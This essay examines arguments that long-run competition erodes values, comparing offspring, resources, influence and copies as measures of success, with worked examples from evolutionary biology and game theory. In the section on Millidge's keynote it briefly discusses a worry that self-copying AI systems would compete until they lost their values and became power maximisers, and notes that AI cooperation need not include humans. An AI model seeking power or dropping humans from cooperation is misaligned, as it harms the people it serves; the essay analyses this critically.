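# What does competition select for? Offspring, resources, influence and copies in arguments that competition erodes values

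## Why does the claim that competition erodes values need a unit of success?

According to the claim that competition erodes values, if people, firms, states or machines compete for long enough, values that do not help their holders win will dwindle, however much their holders care about them. A value here is anything an agent tries to bring about or protect for its own sake, such as leisure, beauty, a large family or the relief of suffering. The mechanism comes from evolutionary biology, and some of the premises go back to Thomas Malthus, the English demographer who argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. Philosophers and economists who write about the far future have discussed the prediction most in recent decades, especially the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

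The spread of farming is the usual historical precedent. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the foragers they displaced, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if they could have. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition brings about in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

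The farmers had more people and land than the foragers, but worse health. A forager who judged ways of life by health would have called the farmers the losers and still lost the hunting grounds. The outcome of a competition therefore depends on which quantity decides it, and that quantity may be one that nobody cares about. A currency here means a quantity used to measure competitive success. The governing currency in a given setting is the one whose growth actually determines which values become more common or more powerful. Writers on the erosion of values have counted offspring, shares of resources, influence and copies of agents, and have not always noticed when they switched between them.

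### The argument in premises

Stripped down, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People hold different values, and partly because of those values some people are more successful than others.
2. Values pass from their present holders to later ones.
3. Success compounds: whoever has more of it now is better placed to gain more later.
4. So, if the competition goes on long enough, the values of the less successful shrink as a share of the whole.

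*On the Dynamics of Human Behavior*, by the economist Nathan Nunn (2022), supports the second premise and half of the first. It describes great variation in beliefs and values around the world, and observes that people learn many of them socially and pass them down across generations. The other half of the first premise, that differences in values cause differences in success, needs separate evidence, because many differences in success are due to luck. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, with the card game War. The game is pure chance, so no player is better than another, and Carlsmith hesitates to call it competition at all. A world where success depended only on chance would not select for any value. Carlsmith also singles out the third premise, saying that the competition of interest is the kind where winning builds on itself.

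The conclusion is about shares, so a value can lose ground even while the number of people who hold it grows every year, if the holders of rival values multiply faster. The conclusion also depends on the competition continuing, which is a substantial condition. Assadi names three things that could end the competition: a world government that bans advantageous but unwanted practices, strong coordination among many states or other actors, or a military technology that favours defence so heavily that a community can ignore its competitors.

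Even if all of that is true, the argument has a gap because "success" is undefined. If success means wealth, the first premise is a claim about which values make people rich. If it means having children, the premise is a claim about which values lead to large families. Either claim may be true, but the conclusion follows only if "success" means the same thing in every premise. Suppose a lawyer who loves work bills eighty hours a week, grows rich and has no children. If success is wealth, the first premise holds for the lawyer's love of work. But if the second premise relies on parents bringing up children in their own values, it doesn't apply to this lawyer. A reader who misses the change in meaning may conclude that love of work must spread, when the premises have shown only that it makes people rich.

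Carlsmith uses power as the unit of success. In its simplest form, the argument is that power wins competitions and is different from goodness, so trading goodness for power can put someone ahead of those who refuse the trade. Carlsmith acknowledges that the terms "winning" and "competition" are loose. The talk's examples are evolution, where biologists count offspring; war, where generals count territory; rivalry between firms, where shareholders count profit or market share; and the contest of ideas for people's minds, where preachers count converts. Because "power" can refer to any of these measures, the argument is hard to deny but also hard to apply. For example, it doesn't settle whether competition would eliminate a taste for leisure, which might leave a person with less money but just as many children.

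Other writers stipulate that influence and population share go together. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, an essay on the prospects of people who care about the very long term, treats a group as having high influence over the future if and only if it makes up a large part of the population for a long time. This equivalence depends on simplifying assumptions that the essay states openly, including that nobody permanently locks in a set of values. Without them it clearly fails, since a small landowning class can rule a country of peasants for centuries.

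### Hanson's dream time

The standard version of the erosion argument is Robin Hanson's blog essay *This is the Dream Time* (2009). The title borrows an Aboriginal Australian idea of a time whose events establish a society's values and laws. Hanson applies it to the present age, which he sees as a brief exception between two very long periods, the foraging past and the distant future. In both, people live near subsistence and behave in ways that fit their circumstances.

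The reasoning starts from income per person, which rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, as it does now. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009), a survey published the same year, put population growth at just over 1 per cent a year and economic growth over the previous three decades at about 3 per cent. Hanson argues that no economy can keep this up. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Fertility could easily outpace an economy near its limits. Rich countries have fewer children, but some groups within them, such as the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, grow much faster than their neighbours. Unless strong central controls prevent it, such groups will eventually outgrow the economy, and income per person will fall back towards subsistence.

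Hanson gives seven reasons why people today hold so many false beliefs and "non-adaptive values". Some concern the speed of change, and others the skill of modern storytellers and advertisers. The reason that matters most to this argument is wealth, which acts as a buffer. A rich person can act on a mistaken belief or an unhelpful value and still live long and happily, where a forager who did so might starve. Hanson expects the people of the far future, who will lack this buffer, to be basically happy but to have little room for values that do not help them.

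Assadi adds a second reason why the present slack may be temporary. Technology has been changing too fast for selection to eliminate many disadvantageous practices, because a practice that suits one generation's machines is out of date before it can spread everywhere. Assadi's admittedly controversial example is that nuclear power is restricted more tightly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. If technology stopped changing so fast, rival institutions would face the same conditions long enough for the better competitors to displace the rest.

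The dream-time argument measures success mostly in offspring. In it, subsistence returns because people are free to have as many children as they choose. Hanson's imagined descendants first shake their heads at the fall in birth rates, when people took "far less than full advantage of the reproductive opportunities our wealth offered". A sequel, *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* (Hanson, 2021), leaves little doubt, because it explains adaptive behaviour as doing things that bring more descendants. Hanson's *On Evolved Values*, from the same year, predicts that our descendants will come to value descendants as such.

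The 2009 essay is not quite consistent about this. The same descendants also lament spending on medicine that did not make people healthier and on schooling that did not make them more productive, which are failures by the standards of health and output. Measured by offspring, a mother of nine who wastes money on useless medicine still does better than a childless engineer who wastes nothing. The role of wealth also depends on what one counts. In Hanson's argument, wealth lets people get away with unhelpful values. If success is measured in resources, a person who spends wealth on an unhelpful value has already become less successful. The two measures can both imply that the indulgent rich will lose in the end, but they differ on when the losing starts and who gains by it.

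On the evidence the essay offers, the claim about physical limits is strong, but the forecast of who will inherit is much weaker. Much could change before growth reaches those limits, even if it does so within a million years. Fast-growing groups also have to keep their children's allegiance, generation after generation. Bostrom notes that the Hutterites have grown despite high rates of defection, which shows that high fertility can outweigh the loss of members, but also that the loss is considerable. In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), Hanson criticises his essay on other grounds, faulting himself for comparing three eras without asking how behaviour changes within the present one, and for giving little thought to how painful a return of strong selection might be.

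### Four currencies

**Offspring** means surviving children and, over longer spans, descendants. Parents can pass on a value through inherited temperament and through upbringing, and Bostrom expects both to operate. If present conditions lasted long enough, he argues, biological evolution would produce people with an aversion to contraceptives, a strong desire for big families and perhaps less inclination towards long education, and cultural transmission might produce the same result sooner. Neither route is fully reliable, since children can reject what their parents taught them. The human body and the labour of raising children limit how fast a group can grow. Bostrom gives the average for a Hutterite woman as nine children. If half are daughters, all survive and none leaves, and a generation takes 30 years, the population grows by about 5 per cent a year, and hardly any human group could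 grow much faster.

**Resource share** is the fraction of all wealth, compute, energy or territory that a person or organisation controls. (If AI systems act on behalf of that person or organisation, it is their principal.) By this measure, a value can become more successful without anyone new being born or persuaded to hold it. An investor who keeps the same values for fifty years while their fortune grows puts more and more resources at the service of those values. Death interrupts this, because the money goes to heirs or trustees who may want something else. Assadi counts such successions among the major reasons why values change over time, and suggests that indefinite life extension could remove this one. How fast a holding grows depends on the rate of return and how much of the return the owner consumes, but its share of the total also depends on how fast other holdings grow, and cannot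 exceed 100%.

**Influence** is the power to change prices, rules or other people's decisions. Measuring it would mean counting the decisions that came out differently, but there is no natural unit for that. A voter's changed mind, a shift in the price of grain and a new clause in a constitution can't be added together. A value spreads through persuasion, example or rules that bind people who do not share it. People who adopt it keep their own children and money, so its source can gain influence while having neither. Influence is limited by the audience's attention and by rival persuaders, and people who have changed their minds once can change them again. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that some values are easier to persuade people of than others, regardless of the resources behind them.

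**Copies** are running instances of an agent, or models derived from it. Duplication passes on a value far more exactly than upbringing does. Before AI agents were in general use, writers worked this case out for uploads, which are human minds scanned and run as software. In a longer paper published in 2009, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom points out that an upload could replicate as fast as a large piece of software can be copied, perhaps in minutes or hours, and that the replica would have all the original's skills from the start. The number of copies could grow explosively if there were a lot of spare computing power to store and run them, but could not grow at all if there were none.

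When success is counted in copies, we need to ask whose values the count measures, a question that rarely arises with children. Carlsmith separates the labour, the values that direct the labour, and the things valued. When parents hire a security guard, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' concern for their children directs it, and the children are the things valued. If they hire a thousand guards, there is more labour, but the parents' concern still directs it. Likewise, a count of AI agents measures how widely the model's own dispositions have spread. It measures the reach of the principal's values only to the extent that the agents act on them.

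### The selection coefficient

The arithmetic of the erosion argument is the same in every currency. Suppose holders of one value have a total of P (people, dollars, running agents) that grows at the rate r₁ a year, and holders of another have a total of Q that grows at r₂. Each grows exponentially:

P(t) = P(0) · e^(r₁t) and Q(t) = Q(0) · e^(r₂t)

Divide the first by the second, and the odds between the two types at time t are

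P(t)/Q(t) = [P(0)/Q(0)] · e^(st), where s = r₁ − r₂

The selection coefficient, s, is the difference between the two growth rates per unit of time. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, a study of competing cancer cells, uses the same derivation to predict the result of mixing two cell lines from how fast each grows alone. The prediction works only if the two lines do not interact.

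A small s has a large effect if it persists. At s = 0.01 a year, the odds double in about 69 years, because e^0.69 is about 2. Two values that each start at 50 per cent are then at 67 and 33 per cent.

| Selection coefficient (per year) | Odds double in | The losing value falls from 99% to 1% in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 years | 9,190 years |
| 0.01 | 69 years | 919 years |
| 0.05 | 14 years | 184 years |

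The bottom row corresponds roughly to the gap between families of nine and families that only replace themselves. No large society has turned over within 184 years in this way, because s has not stayed constant. Children leave, and birth rates change. Even when s is constant, a share follows an S-shaped curve. It changes slowly while the advancing type is rare, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the end, so a value that will vanish can look safe for centuries.

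The evolutionary biologist Luis-Miguel Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, warns against some mistakes that biologists make with this number. One is to use the ratio of the growth rates instead of the difference. Suppose one pair of groups grows at 2 and 1 per cent a year, and another pair at 11 and 10 per cent. The ratio is 2 in the first pair and 1.1 in the second, so the advantage looks much larger in the first. Yet in both pairs s is 0.01 and the odds double in 69 years. Another mistake is to compare a coefficient per year with a coefficient per generation. The yearly figure must first be multiplied by the length of a generation in years. For humans, 0.01 a year comes to 0.3 over a generation of 30 years. For software that someone copies every day, it comes to less than 0.00003 per round of copying. A comparison between families and AI agents should therefore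 state everything per year.

Chevin also shows that s can change as a population becomes crowded and as the proportions of the two types change. In one of the paper's scenarios, two types grow at different speeds but have the same carrying capacity, the largest number that their environment can support. The faster type's share rises at first, but as the population approaches carrying capacity, s falls towards zero and the proportions stop changing. This matters for the dream-time argument, which is about what happens near carrying capacity. A group that grew quickly in rich times will keep displacing its neighbours only if it still has some advantage when everyone is poor, for instance by continuing to raise children at an income at which others stop.

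The rates r₁ and r₂ have to be growth rates of something, so a value has a separate selection coefficient for offspring, for resources, and for each other unit of success. These coefficients can differ in sign, and a value can also reduce growth in one unit without affecting growth in another.

### Four people over thirty years

In an invented example, four people of the same age start with equal savings and earn equal incomes. None yet has children, an audience or any software.

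The first has four children and spends all income, so the savings neither grow nor shrink. The second has no children, lives on a salary and leaves the savings invested at 7 per cent a year, so after 30 years they have grown to 7.6 times their original size. The third has one child and gives all spare income to a campaign for an idea. Some 200,000 people take up the idea and change how they vote or what they buy. The fourth also has one child and runs a business in which 5,000 AI agents do the work, but spends most of the revenue on renting computing power.

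| | Children | Savings (start = 1) | People who decide differently because of them | AI agents running for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | **4** | 1.0 | 30 | 0 |
| Investor | 0 | **7.6** | 50 | 0 |
| Donor | 1 | 1.0 | **200,000** | 0 |
| Operator | 1 | 1.5 | 3,000 | **5,000** |

Everyone comes first in one column, and the parent and the investor swap places between children and savings. In savings, the coefficient between them is 0.068 a year in the investor's favour, and the odds have moved from even to 7.6 to 1. The investor has no descendants, so there is no growth rate to compare in children. A biologist counting only children and a banker counting only savings would therefore disagree about whether the investor's prudence was dying out or taking over.

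The savings column makes three of the four look more successful than they are, because success here means a share of total wealth, and total wealth has grown. If it grew at 3 per cent a year, it is now 2.4 times as large as it was. The investor's share has tripled. The operator has 50 per cent more savings but has lost more than a third of the original share. The parent and the donor have the same savings as at the start, so they have lost nearly three fifths of their original shares.

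The leads also differ in how well they last. The parent's four children will probably outlive the parent, though some may reject the parent's values. The investor has no children, so the fortune may go to a person or a foundation with other aims. The donor's idea is in the minds of 200,000 people and will change in ways the donor cannot control. The operator's lead is the most fragile, because the agents run only while the rent is paid. The same thirty years covers one generation for the parent, nearly three doublings of the investor's fortune, and enough time for the operator to have replaced every agent thousands of times.

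Ranking the four on a single scale would require conversion rates between offspring, resources, influence and copies. Some conversions are easy. The investor could rent computing power or pay for a campaign like the donor's. Others are slow, one-way or dependent on age. An investor of sixty cannot recover the years needed to raise four children, and the parent cannot turn children into capital, although they may grow up to earn some. If every conversion were easy and quick, the choice of measure would hardly matter, since a lead in any of them would soon become a lead in all. Where conversion is poor, the ranking depends on the contest. In a feud between villages decided by headcount, the parent has four fighters and the investor has none. In a referendum, the donor's 200,000 far outnumber the others' votes. In an auction for computing power, the investor can outbid the operator, whose 5,000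 agents then stop running.

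## Does selection maximise any single quantity?

Biologists have measured competitive success for longer than anyone else, and they still use more than one measure. They call this success fitness, and they broadly agree that it means how fast a type multiplies. The two most common measures are R₀, the average number of offspring an individual produces in a lifetime, and r, the rate at which the type's population grows per year. Both are based on counting offspring, but they can rank two types in opposite orders.

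### Lifetime offspring against speed

Suppose that each individual has only one parent, and that type A has two young at age one and then dies, while type B has three young at age two and then dies. B has more offspring over its lifetime, but A multiplies faster, because it doubles every year while B triples every two years, a yearly factor of √3, or about 1.73. With unlimited room, a single A would have 1,024 descendants after ten years and a single B would have 243. The selection coefficient is 0.14 a year in A's favour.

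Once space runs out, however, the winner depends on which individuals die from crowding. The mathematician Odo Diekmann works out the general case in *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (2004), comparing plants that reproduce in their first year with plants that wait until their second.

In the first case, crowding kills all ages equally, so the same fraction σ of every age group survives each winter. An A has to survive one winter before it breeds, so A multiplies by 2σ a year and holds steady when σ is 0.5. A B has to survive two winters, so B multiplies by 3σ² per generation and holds steady when σ is about 0.58. If A has filled the habitat, survival is 0.5, and a newly arrived B leaves 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 successors, so B dies out. If B got there first, survival is 0.58, and a newly arrived A leaves 2 × 0.58 = 1.15 successors within a year. As its descendants multiply, crowding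 gets worse and survival falls below the level B needs, so A replaces B.

Suppose that crowding kills only newborns, and every newborn that survives its first winter lives to breed. A still holds steady when half its newborns survive, but B needs only a third. In a habitat full of A, each B leaves 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 successors. In a habitat full of B, each A leaves 2 × 1/3 = 0.67. This time B wins whichever type is common at the start.

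| Whom crowding kills | Survival A needs | Survival B needs | Winner | Number that picks the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages equally | 0.50 | 0.58 | A | r |
| Newborns only | 0.50 | 0.33 | B | R₀ |

The outcomes differ because an individual that delays breeding faces the risk from crowding twice if crowding threatens every age, but only once if it threatens only newborns. In the second case, delay is no disadvantage, because in a population of constant size a child born next year makes up as large a share of the total as a child born this year. B's win also depends on a mild second winter. If more than a third of the one-year-olds died of cold, B would average fewer than two young for each newborn that survived its first winter, and A would win.

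Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, gave conditions under which evolution leads to the life history that maximises a fairly simple function. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) credit them as the first to show that how crowding acts can determine whether that function is R₀ or r, so a biologist who picks one without asking how crowding acts is guessing.

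There may also be no winner. Suppose that newborns compete only with newborns, and one-year-olds only with one-year-olds. In a habitat full of A, no one-year-olds are waiting to breed, so a newly arrived B has an uncrowded second winter and does well. In a habitat full of B, the one-year-olds crowd each other. If fewer than two thirds of them survive, a newly arrived A does better by breeding early. Each type then increases when it is rare, so both persist. Their numbers settle where two thirds of the waiting one-year-olds survive, because 3 × 2/3 = 2 and the two types then reproduce equally well. Diekmann concludes that in such cases the idea of a fitness measure makes no sense.

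### When evolution maximises something

The general result is due to Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*. They write a type's long-run growth rate as ρ(X, E), where X is its strategy and E is everything outside the individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including its competitors. They prove that evolution maximises some quantity, whatever range of strategies is available, if and only if there are two functions, ψ and φ, such that

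ρ(X, E) has the same sign as ψ(X) + φ(E).

Here ψ gives every strategy a single score, and φ gives every environment a single number for how favourable it is. A type grows if its score outweighs the harshness of the environment, and otherwise shrinks. Where crowding kills all ages equally, the score is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor (2 for A, 1.73 for B) and φ is the logarithm of σ. Where crowding kills only newborns, the score is the logarithm of lifetime offspring. Where each age group crowds only itself, two survival rates matter separately, so no single number describes how favourable the environment is, and therefore no single score for strategies exists.

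Metz and colleagues consider the condition very restrictive. They suspect that maximisation is so common in published models because theorists, knowingly or not, build their models to allow it. Carlsmith, writing about competition in general, similarly says that competitiveness has no single metric. For the erosion argument, the theorem means that "values that help their holders win" may not refer to a fixed set of values. A value can help its holders in one environment and hurt them in another, and holders partly create each other's environment.

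Where the condition does hold, the type that can maintain its numbers in the worst environment wins, and its growth makes the environment that bad for everyone. Diekmann calls this the pessimisation principle. In the table above, the winner is always the type that needs the lower survival rate. Similarly, if a single resource limits a community of microbes and the community reaches a steady state, the last type left is the one that can live on the least of that resource. The principle resembles Hanson's forecast of a return to subsistence, but it depends on everyone being short of the same thing.

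Selection also does not necessarily maximise the size or safety of the population. In one of Diekmann's examples, a consumer lives on a resource that dies out if it becomes too scarce. Consumers that harvest faster always displace slower ones, because they grow faster at any level of the resource. These replacements continue until a type spreads that harvests so fast that the resource collapses and the consumers starve.

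### Average growth and typical growth

Even when everyone agrees on what to count, luck can make "growth" ambiguous. Suppose a gamble multiplies a person's holdings by either 2 or 0.4, with equal odds. The average multiplier is 1.2, so average holdings grow by 20 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together leave 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the original sum. Over many rounds, about half are wins, so typical holdings are multiplied by about √0.8, or 0.89, each round, a loss of about 11 per cent.

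After 100 rounds, the average holding is about 83 million times the starting sum, but the typical gambler has about one seventy-thousandth of what they started with. Only about one gambler in ten is ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the average. A more cautious player who stakes a third of their holdings each round multiplies them by either 1.33 or 0.8. The average gain is only 6.7 per cent a round, but typical holdings grow by 3.3 per cent a round. If both play for long enough, the cautious player will almost certainly overtake the bold one.

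For simple populations in changing environments, Metz and colleagues therefore measure fitness by the logarithm of the geometric mean, the average that gives 0.89 in the gamble. Like the cautious player, many plants limit their risk, in their case by keeping some seeds dormant for a year or more. This slows growth in good years but, as Diekmann notes, protects the plant against a year of disastrous weather.

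Which average matters depends on whether the members of a group share their luck. Suppose a thousand animals each have an equal chance of leaving 2 successors or an average of 0.4, and each animal's luck is independent of the others'. Good and bad luck largely cancel out within each generation, and the population grows by about 20 per cent. If a single drought or good summer decides the outcome for all of them, the population is in the gambler's position and shrinks over many generations. Recklessness could therefore spread through a large family whose members take separate risks, even though it could ruin an investor who stakes a whole fortune on one bet after another. The distinction also matters in the economics of market selection, which a later section covers.

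### When success depends on who else is there

Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's growth rate depends on how common it and its rivals are. Sometimes being common is an advantage, as in Diekmann's example of which side of the road people drive on. No driver gains by abandoning the left in Britain or the right in continental Europe. Neither rule is better in itself, and whichever is established first stays.

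In other cases, a type does better when it is rare. A population would usually grow faster with many daughters and few sons, since one male can father many young, yet many species have about as many males as females. Diekmann gives the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation. Every child has one father and one mother, so if there are four females for every male, the average male has four times as many children as the average female. A mother who has more sons than her neighbours then gets more grandchildren. Her advantage lasts until the numbers are even, although the extra sons slow the population's growth.

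Competitive advantage can also be circular. In an invented example, conquering states take land from open trading states, trading states grow richer than closed fortress states, and fortress states wear out the conquerors who besiege them. Suppose each kind's annual growth rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point for every percentage point of land held by the kind it beats, and falls by as much for every point held by the kind that beats it. If conquerors hold 60 per cent of the land, traders 30 and fortress states 10, the conquerors grow by 2 per cent a year, the traders shrink by 5 and the fortress states grow by 3. The conquerors' growth at this stage doesn't show that conquest will win in the long run. Once the traders are scarce, the conquerors have little left to take and begin to shrink, and the traders later recover at the expense of the fortress states.

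No single score can describe such a cycle. If conquerors scored higher than traders, and traders higher than fortress states, conquerors would have to score higher than fortress states too. In the previous section's terms, s changes sign as the shares change, so a projection from today's growth rates fails even if those rates are accurate. A declining value may be dying out, or it may be at the low point of a cycle. The difference matters a great deal if the value's last holders could disappear before the cycle turns.

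Successful invaders can drive themselves extinct. Diekmann describes a population of annual plants that alternates between years that are good and bad for seedlings. Plants that breed every second year can invade if their breeding years coincide with the good ones. In some cases, though, their growing numbers disturb the annuals so much that the good and bad years change places. The invaders then always breed in bad years and die out.

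### Does harsh competition preserve cooperation?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge used some of these ideas against the erosion argument in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. The talk's main target was *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. As Millidge describes the worry, AI systems that copy themselves quickly would compete so hard that they would lose their original values and all become identical maximisers of power or reproduction.

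Millidge replies that competition this severe already exists in nature and has not made everything the same. Plankton compete for light in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced the rest. Millidge gives several reasons: returns diminish, energy used for one ability is not available for another, each new species creates opportunities for others, and rivals evolve to counter any species that becomes too common.

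The second half of the argument is that competition produced the values people now fear losing. Humans are products of harsh competition, and Millidge thinks many of their values exist because they helped people compete. A group that works together beats individuals who fight each other. Affection and friendship hold such a group together, while anger and envy lead people to punish those who cheat it. Play and curiosity help people explore. On this account, values mostly drift at random without competition.

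The claim about diversity holds only under certain conditions. Kisdi and Geritz (2016) state that if competitors affect each other through n separate features of the environment, then at most n strategies can coexist, barring special coincidences. This limit still applies when conditions fluctuate, though fluctuations may increase n. An ocean with many nutrients, predators and seasons can support many kinds of plankton. If AI agents affected each other only through a steady price of electricity, n would be one, and a single strategy would remain. Diversity also doesn't guarantee that values survive, since many strategies can coexist without any of them involving kindness, as plankton species apparently do.

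Millidge lists conditions for cooperative values too, among them roughly equal power, gains from trade, and memory of past dealings. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows how much depends on them. Two parties can each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3. A cheat facing a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, and if both cheat, each gets 1. In a single meeting, cheating pays better whatever the other party does. Now suppose that after each meeting there is a probability p of another, and that anyone who cheats once meets only cheating from then on. Permanent cooperation brings 3 per meeting. Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later meeting. Cooperation pays if

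3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p), that is, if p ≥ 1/2.

Repetition can sustain cooperation between equals who are more likely than not to meet again. Without repetition, cooperation needs some other support, such as a reputation that the next partner knows about.

Unequal power is harder to make up for. Suppose one party is so strong that the other's retaliation still leaves it with 4 per meeting instead of 1. It gets 3 per meeting from cooperating, but 5 and then 4 from cheating, so it does better by cheating even if the meetings go on forever. The weak could change this by acting together. Millidge points out that being more powerful than any one party is very different from being more powerful than all of them together. Cooperation can therefore survive inequality as long as a coalition of the weak can still hurt the strong.

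In the online discussion of the talk, one commenter argued that cooperation grew up among humans of similar power but did little for other animals, which could not retaliate. Another distinguished caring about friends for their own sake from cooperating because it is useful. A clever agent that cooperated only for its usefulness would drop its allies as soon as they stopped being useful, so competition could preserve cooperative behaviour without preserving friendship. Someone defending the talk conceded that competition does not always produce goodness, and that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans. Even with these concessions, Millidge's argument defeats the claim that harsh competition must destroy every value worth having, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who expects to be weak or easy to replace.

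### Is "the fittest survive" an empty claim?

If biologists have no fixed measure of fitness, an old objection to Darwin becomes harder to dismiss. The objection is that if "fittest" just means "those that survive", then "the fittest survive" would be true whatever happened, and so would not be a law of nature. The claim that competition spreads the values that help their holders compete has the same problem if we call love of leisure competitive just because it spreads, or uncompetitive just because it dies out.

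The objection holds against anyone who chooses the currency after seeing the result. A researcher can answer it by naming the currency beforehand, working out what it predicts and looking for cases where the prediction could fail. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985) did this for foraging bees in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*. Bees carry nectar home in a pouch called the crop, and they often leave a plentiful source with the crop only partly full. This looks wasteful, since the bee has already made the journey.

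The experimenters compared two quantities that a bee might maximise. Let G be the energy in the nectar a bee collects on a trip, C the energy it spends and T the time it takes, including the time in the hive between trips. The bee's rate of delivery is then (G − C)/T, and its efficiency is (G − C)/C. Both calculations allowed for the weight of the load, with each extra milligram raising the energy used in flight by an estimated 1 per cent. Each new flower yields the same amount of nectar, but flying on to the next one takes more energy than before, so a bee can do better on either measure by going home before it is full.

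The two currencies imply very different stopping points. A bee with average travel and handling times that flies for 20 seconds between flowers would maximise its rate by visiting 55 flowers, which fills its crop, but would maximise its efficiency by stopping after 19.

The team trained twelve marked bees to feed 30 metres from their hive at three artificial flowers, each holding one microlitre of sugar solution. An experimenter refilled each flower after every visit, so the food never ran out. A sliding cover kept each bee in the air for a set time before it could reach the next flower. The average time ranged from about 4 to 50 seconds across bees. The team watched eight trips by each bee and analysed the last four.

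The number of flowers the bees visited was far from the predictions for rate (p < 0.001) but did not differ significantly from those for efficiency. The match with efficiency was looser at long flight times, and a test with only twelve bees could have missed a modest discrepancy. Efficiency still predicted the visits better than rate did when the team doubled or halved the assumed energy use.

Schmid-Hempel and colleagues explain the result by what limits a bee's foraging. A worker with a fixed number of hours to forage would bring home the most energy by maximising its gain per hour. But a worker's ability to fly seems to wear out with use. If it can use only a fixed amount of energy on flight in its life, it brings home the most by maximising its gain per unit of energy used. A hive that can raise only a limited number of workers in a season would then do better with efficient foragers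 than with fast ones.

Later work has questioned part of this. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* found that bees carrying the same load used more energy when the food source was more rewarding. If energy use depends on the reward rather than the weight carried, the efficiency explanation for half-full crops loses support. Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016), in *Honeybee economics*, describe a conflict between the two currencies, because a bee's need for food favours a fast intake, while the large amount of energy needed to keep warm favours efficiency. It is still unclear which currency explains the bees' behaviour, but the efficiency explanation is not empty, since evidence like this can weaken it.

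Forecasts about values can meet the same standard. For example, "Thrifty families will own a larger share of private wealth in thirty years than they do now" specifies a quantity and a date and could turn out to be false, whereas "Thrift will spread if it is competitive" is compatible with any outcome.

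## Which values last if success means descendants?

*On Evolved Values* argues in several steps for Hanson's prediction that our descendants will value descendants as such. Selection favours creatures that do whatever leaves the most descendants in the long run. If they have brains, it also favours brains with habits that lead to this behaviour. Economists often describe a decision-maker as having beliefs about what will happen and values that rank the outcomes. In those terms, a well-adapted creature behaves as if it had accurate beliefs and wanted more descendants than its rivals, at least in the environment where its ancestors evolved.

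A creature can behave this way without wanting descendants. A robin that feeds its chicks needs no idea of grandchildren. Humans can think abstractly, but Hanson describes their values as still "a big mess of opaque habits and desires". Hanson expects that with enough further selection, people will know plainly that they value descendants and will decide what to do on that basis. The reason is that a habit suits only the conditions that shaped it. A desire for sex reliably led to children until contraception became available. Someone who wants descendants themselves can adjust to contraception, or to any later invention, without waiting for a new desire to evolve.

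Hanson applies the argument to biological and artificial descendants, to teams or communities that reproduce as units, and to life under mobs, democracies or autocracies. Hanson sees no way out except to stop evolution or slow it drastically. This would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens, and might lead to slow decay. In a note added the same day, Hanson allows that there may be many equilibria and that maximising reproduction might also serve other values in some of them, but doubts that such an arrangement would last.

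### Would selection produce a direct wish for descendants?

The argument is weakest where it moves from behaving as if one wanted descendants to actually wanting them. The economists Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, ask why people care about food and sex when these matter to selection only because they lead to offspring. They answer that one lifetime contains too few births to learn from.

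Suppose that option A brings one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. A is better, with an average of 1.67 children against 1.33. A person who cares only about offspring tries each option once, keeps the one that brought more children and tosses a coin if they tie. This person settles on B a third of the time, and so averages 1.56. A person born with a taste for A always chooses it. After ten generations, people with the taste would have about twice as many descendants as people who experiment.

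This explains why evolution has produced indirect desires so far, but it doesn't refute Hanson's forecast. The experimenter in the example learns only from personal experience. A person who can read the birth records of a million families has plenty of data, so wanting descendants directly is less of a handicap. The example also assumes that A stays better than B long enough for a taste to evolve. If the link between everyday pleasures and children keeps changing, as it did with contraception, inherited tastes become poor guides. Hanson's step is therefore most plausible for well-informed minds in a fast-changing world, provided selection has enough time to act.

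Even if success means descendants, selection acts on how many people leave, not on how much they want them. If capable people who mildly want children raise more of them than incapable people who passionately want them, the average desire for children will fall.

### The purple argument

Some people reply that they can win through culture instead of children. Hanson answers with the example of someone whose actions make the colour purple more popular. Something led this person to promote purple, such as temperament, upbringing or a community's customs, and Hanson treats these causes and the love of purple as one package. If spreading purple does not help the rest of the package reproduce, and the rest is reproducing less than its rivals, fewer people will promote purple. Its popularity will stop growing and will probably decline.

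Hanson says the same about altruism. If someone builds a useful bridge and has fewer children as a result, later generations have the bridge but include fewer people inclined to build others. He asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts now and fewer later.

The argument depends on what we count as reproduction, and even for genes "more descendants" is not exactly right. As one reader of Hanson's essay pointed out, biologists use inclusive fitness, which also counts relatives who are not descendants, because a gene can spread by making its bearers help other bearers of the same gene. Biologists weight each relative by relatedness, the fraction of their genes that two individuals can expect to share through common descent. It is 1/2 for a person's own child and 1/4 for a niece or nephew. Suppose a woman gives up having one child, and her help allows her sister to raise three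 more. She loses 1/2 and gains 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, so a gene for helping becomes more common, although she has fewer descendants. Worker honeybees are an extreme case, since most raise their mother's young and have none of their own.

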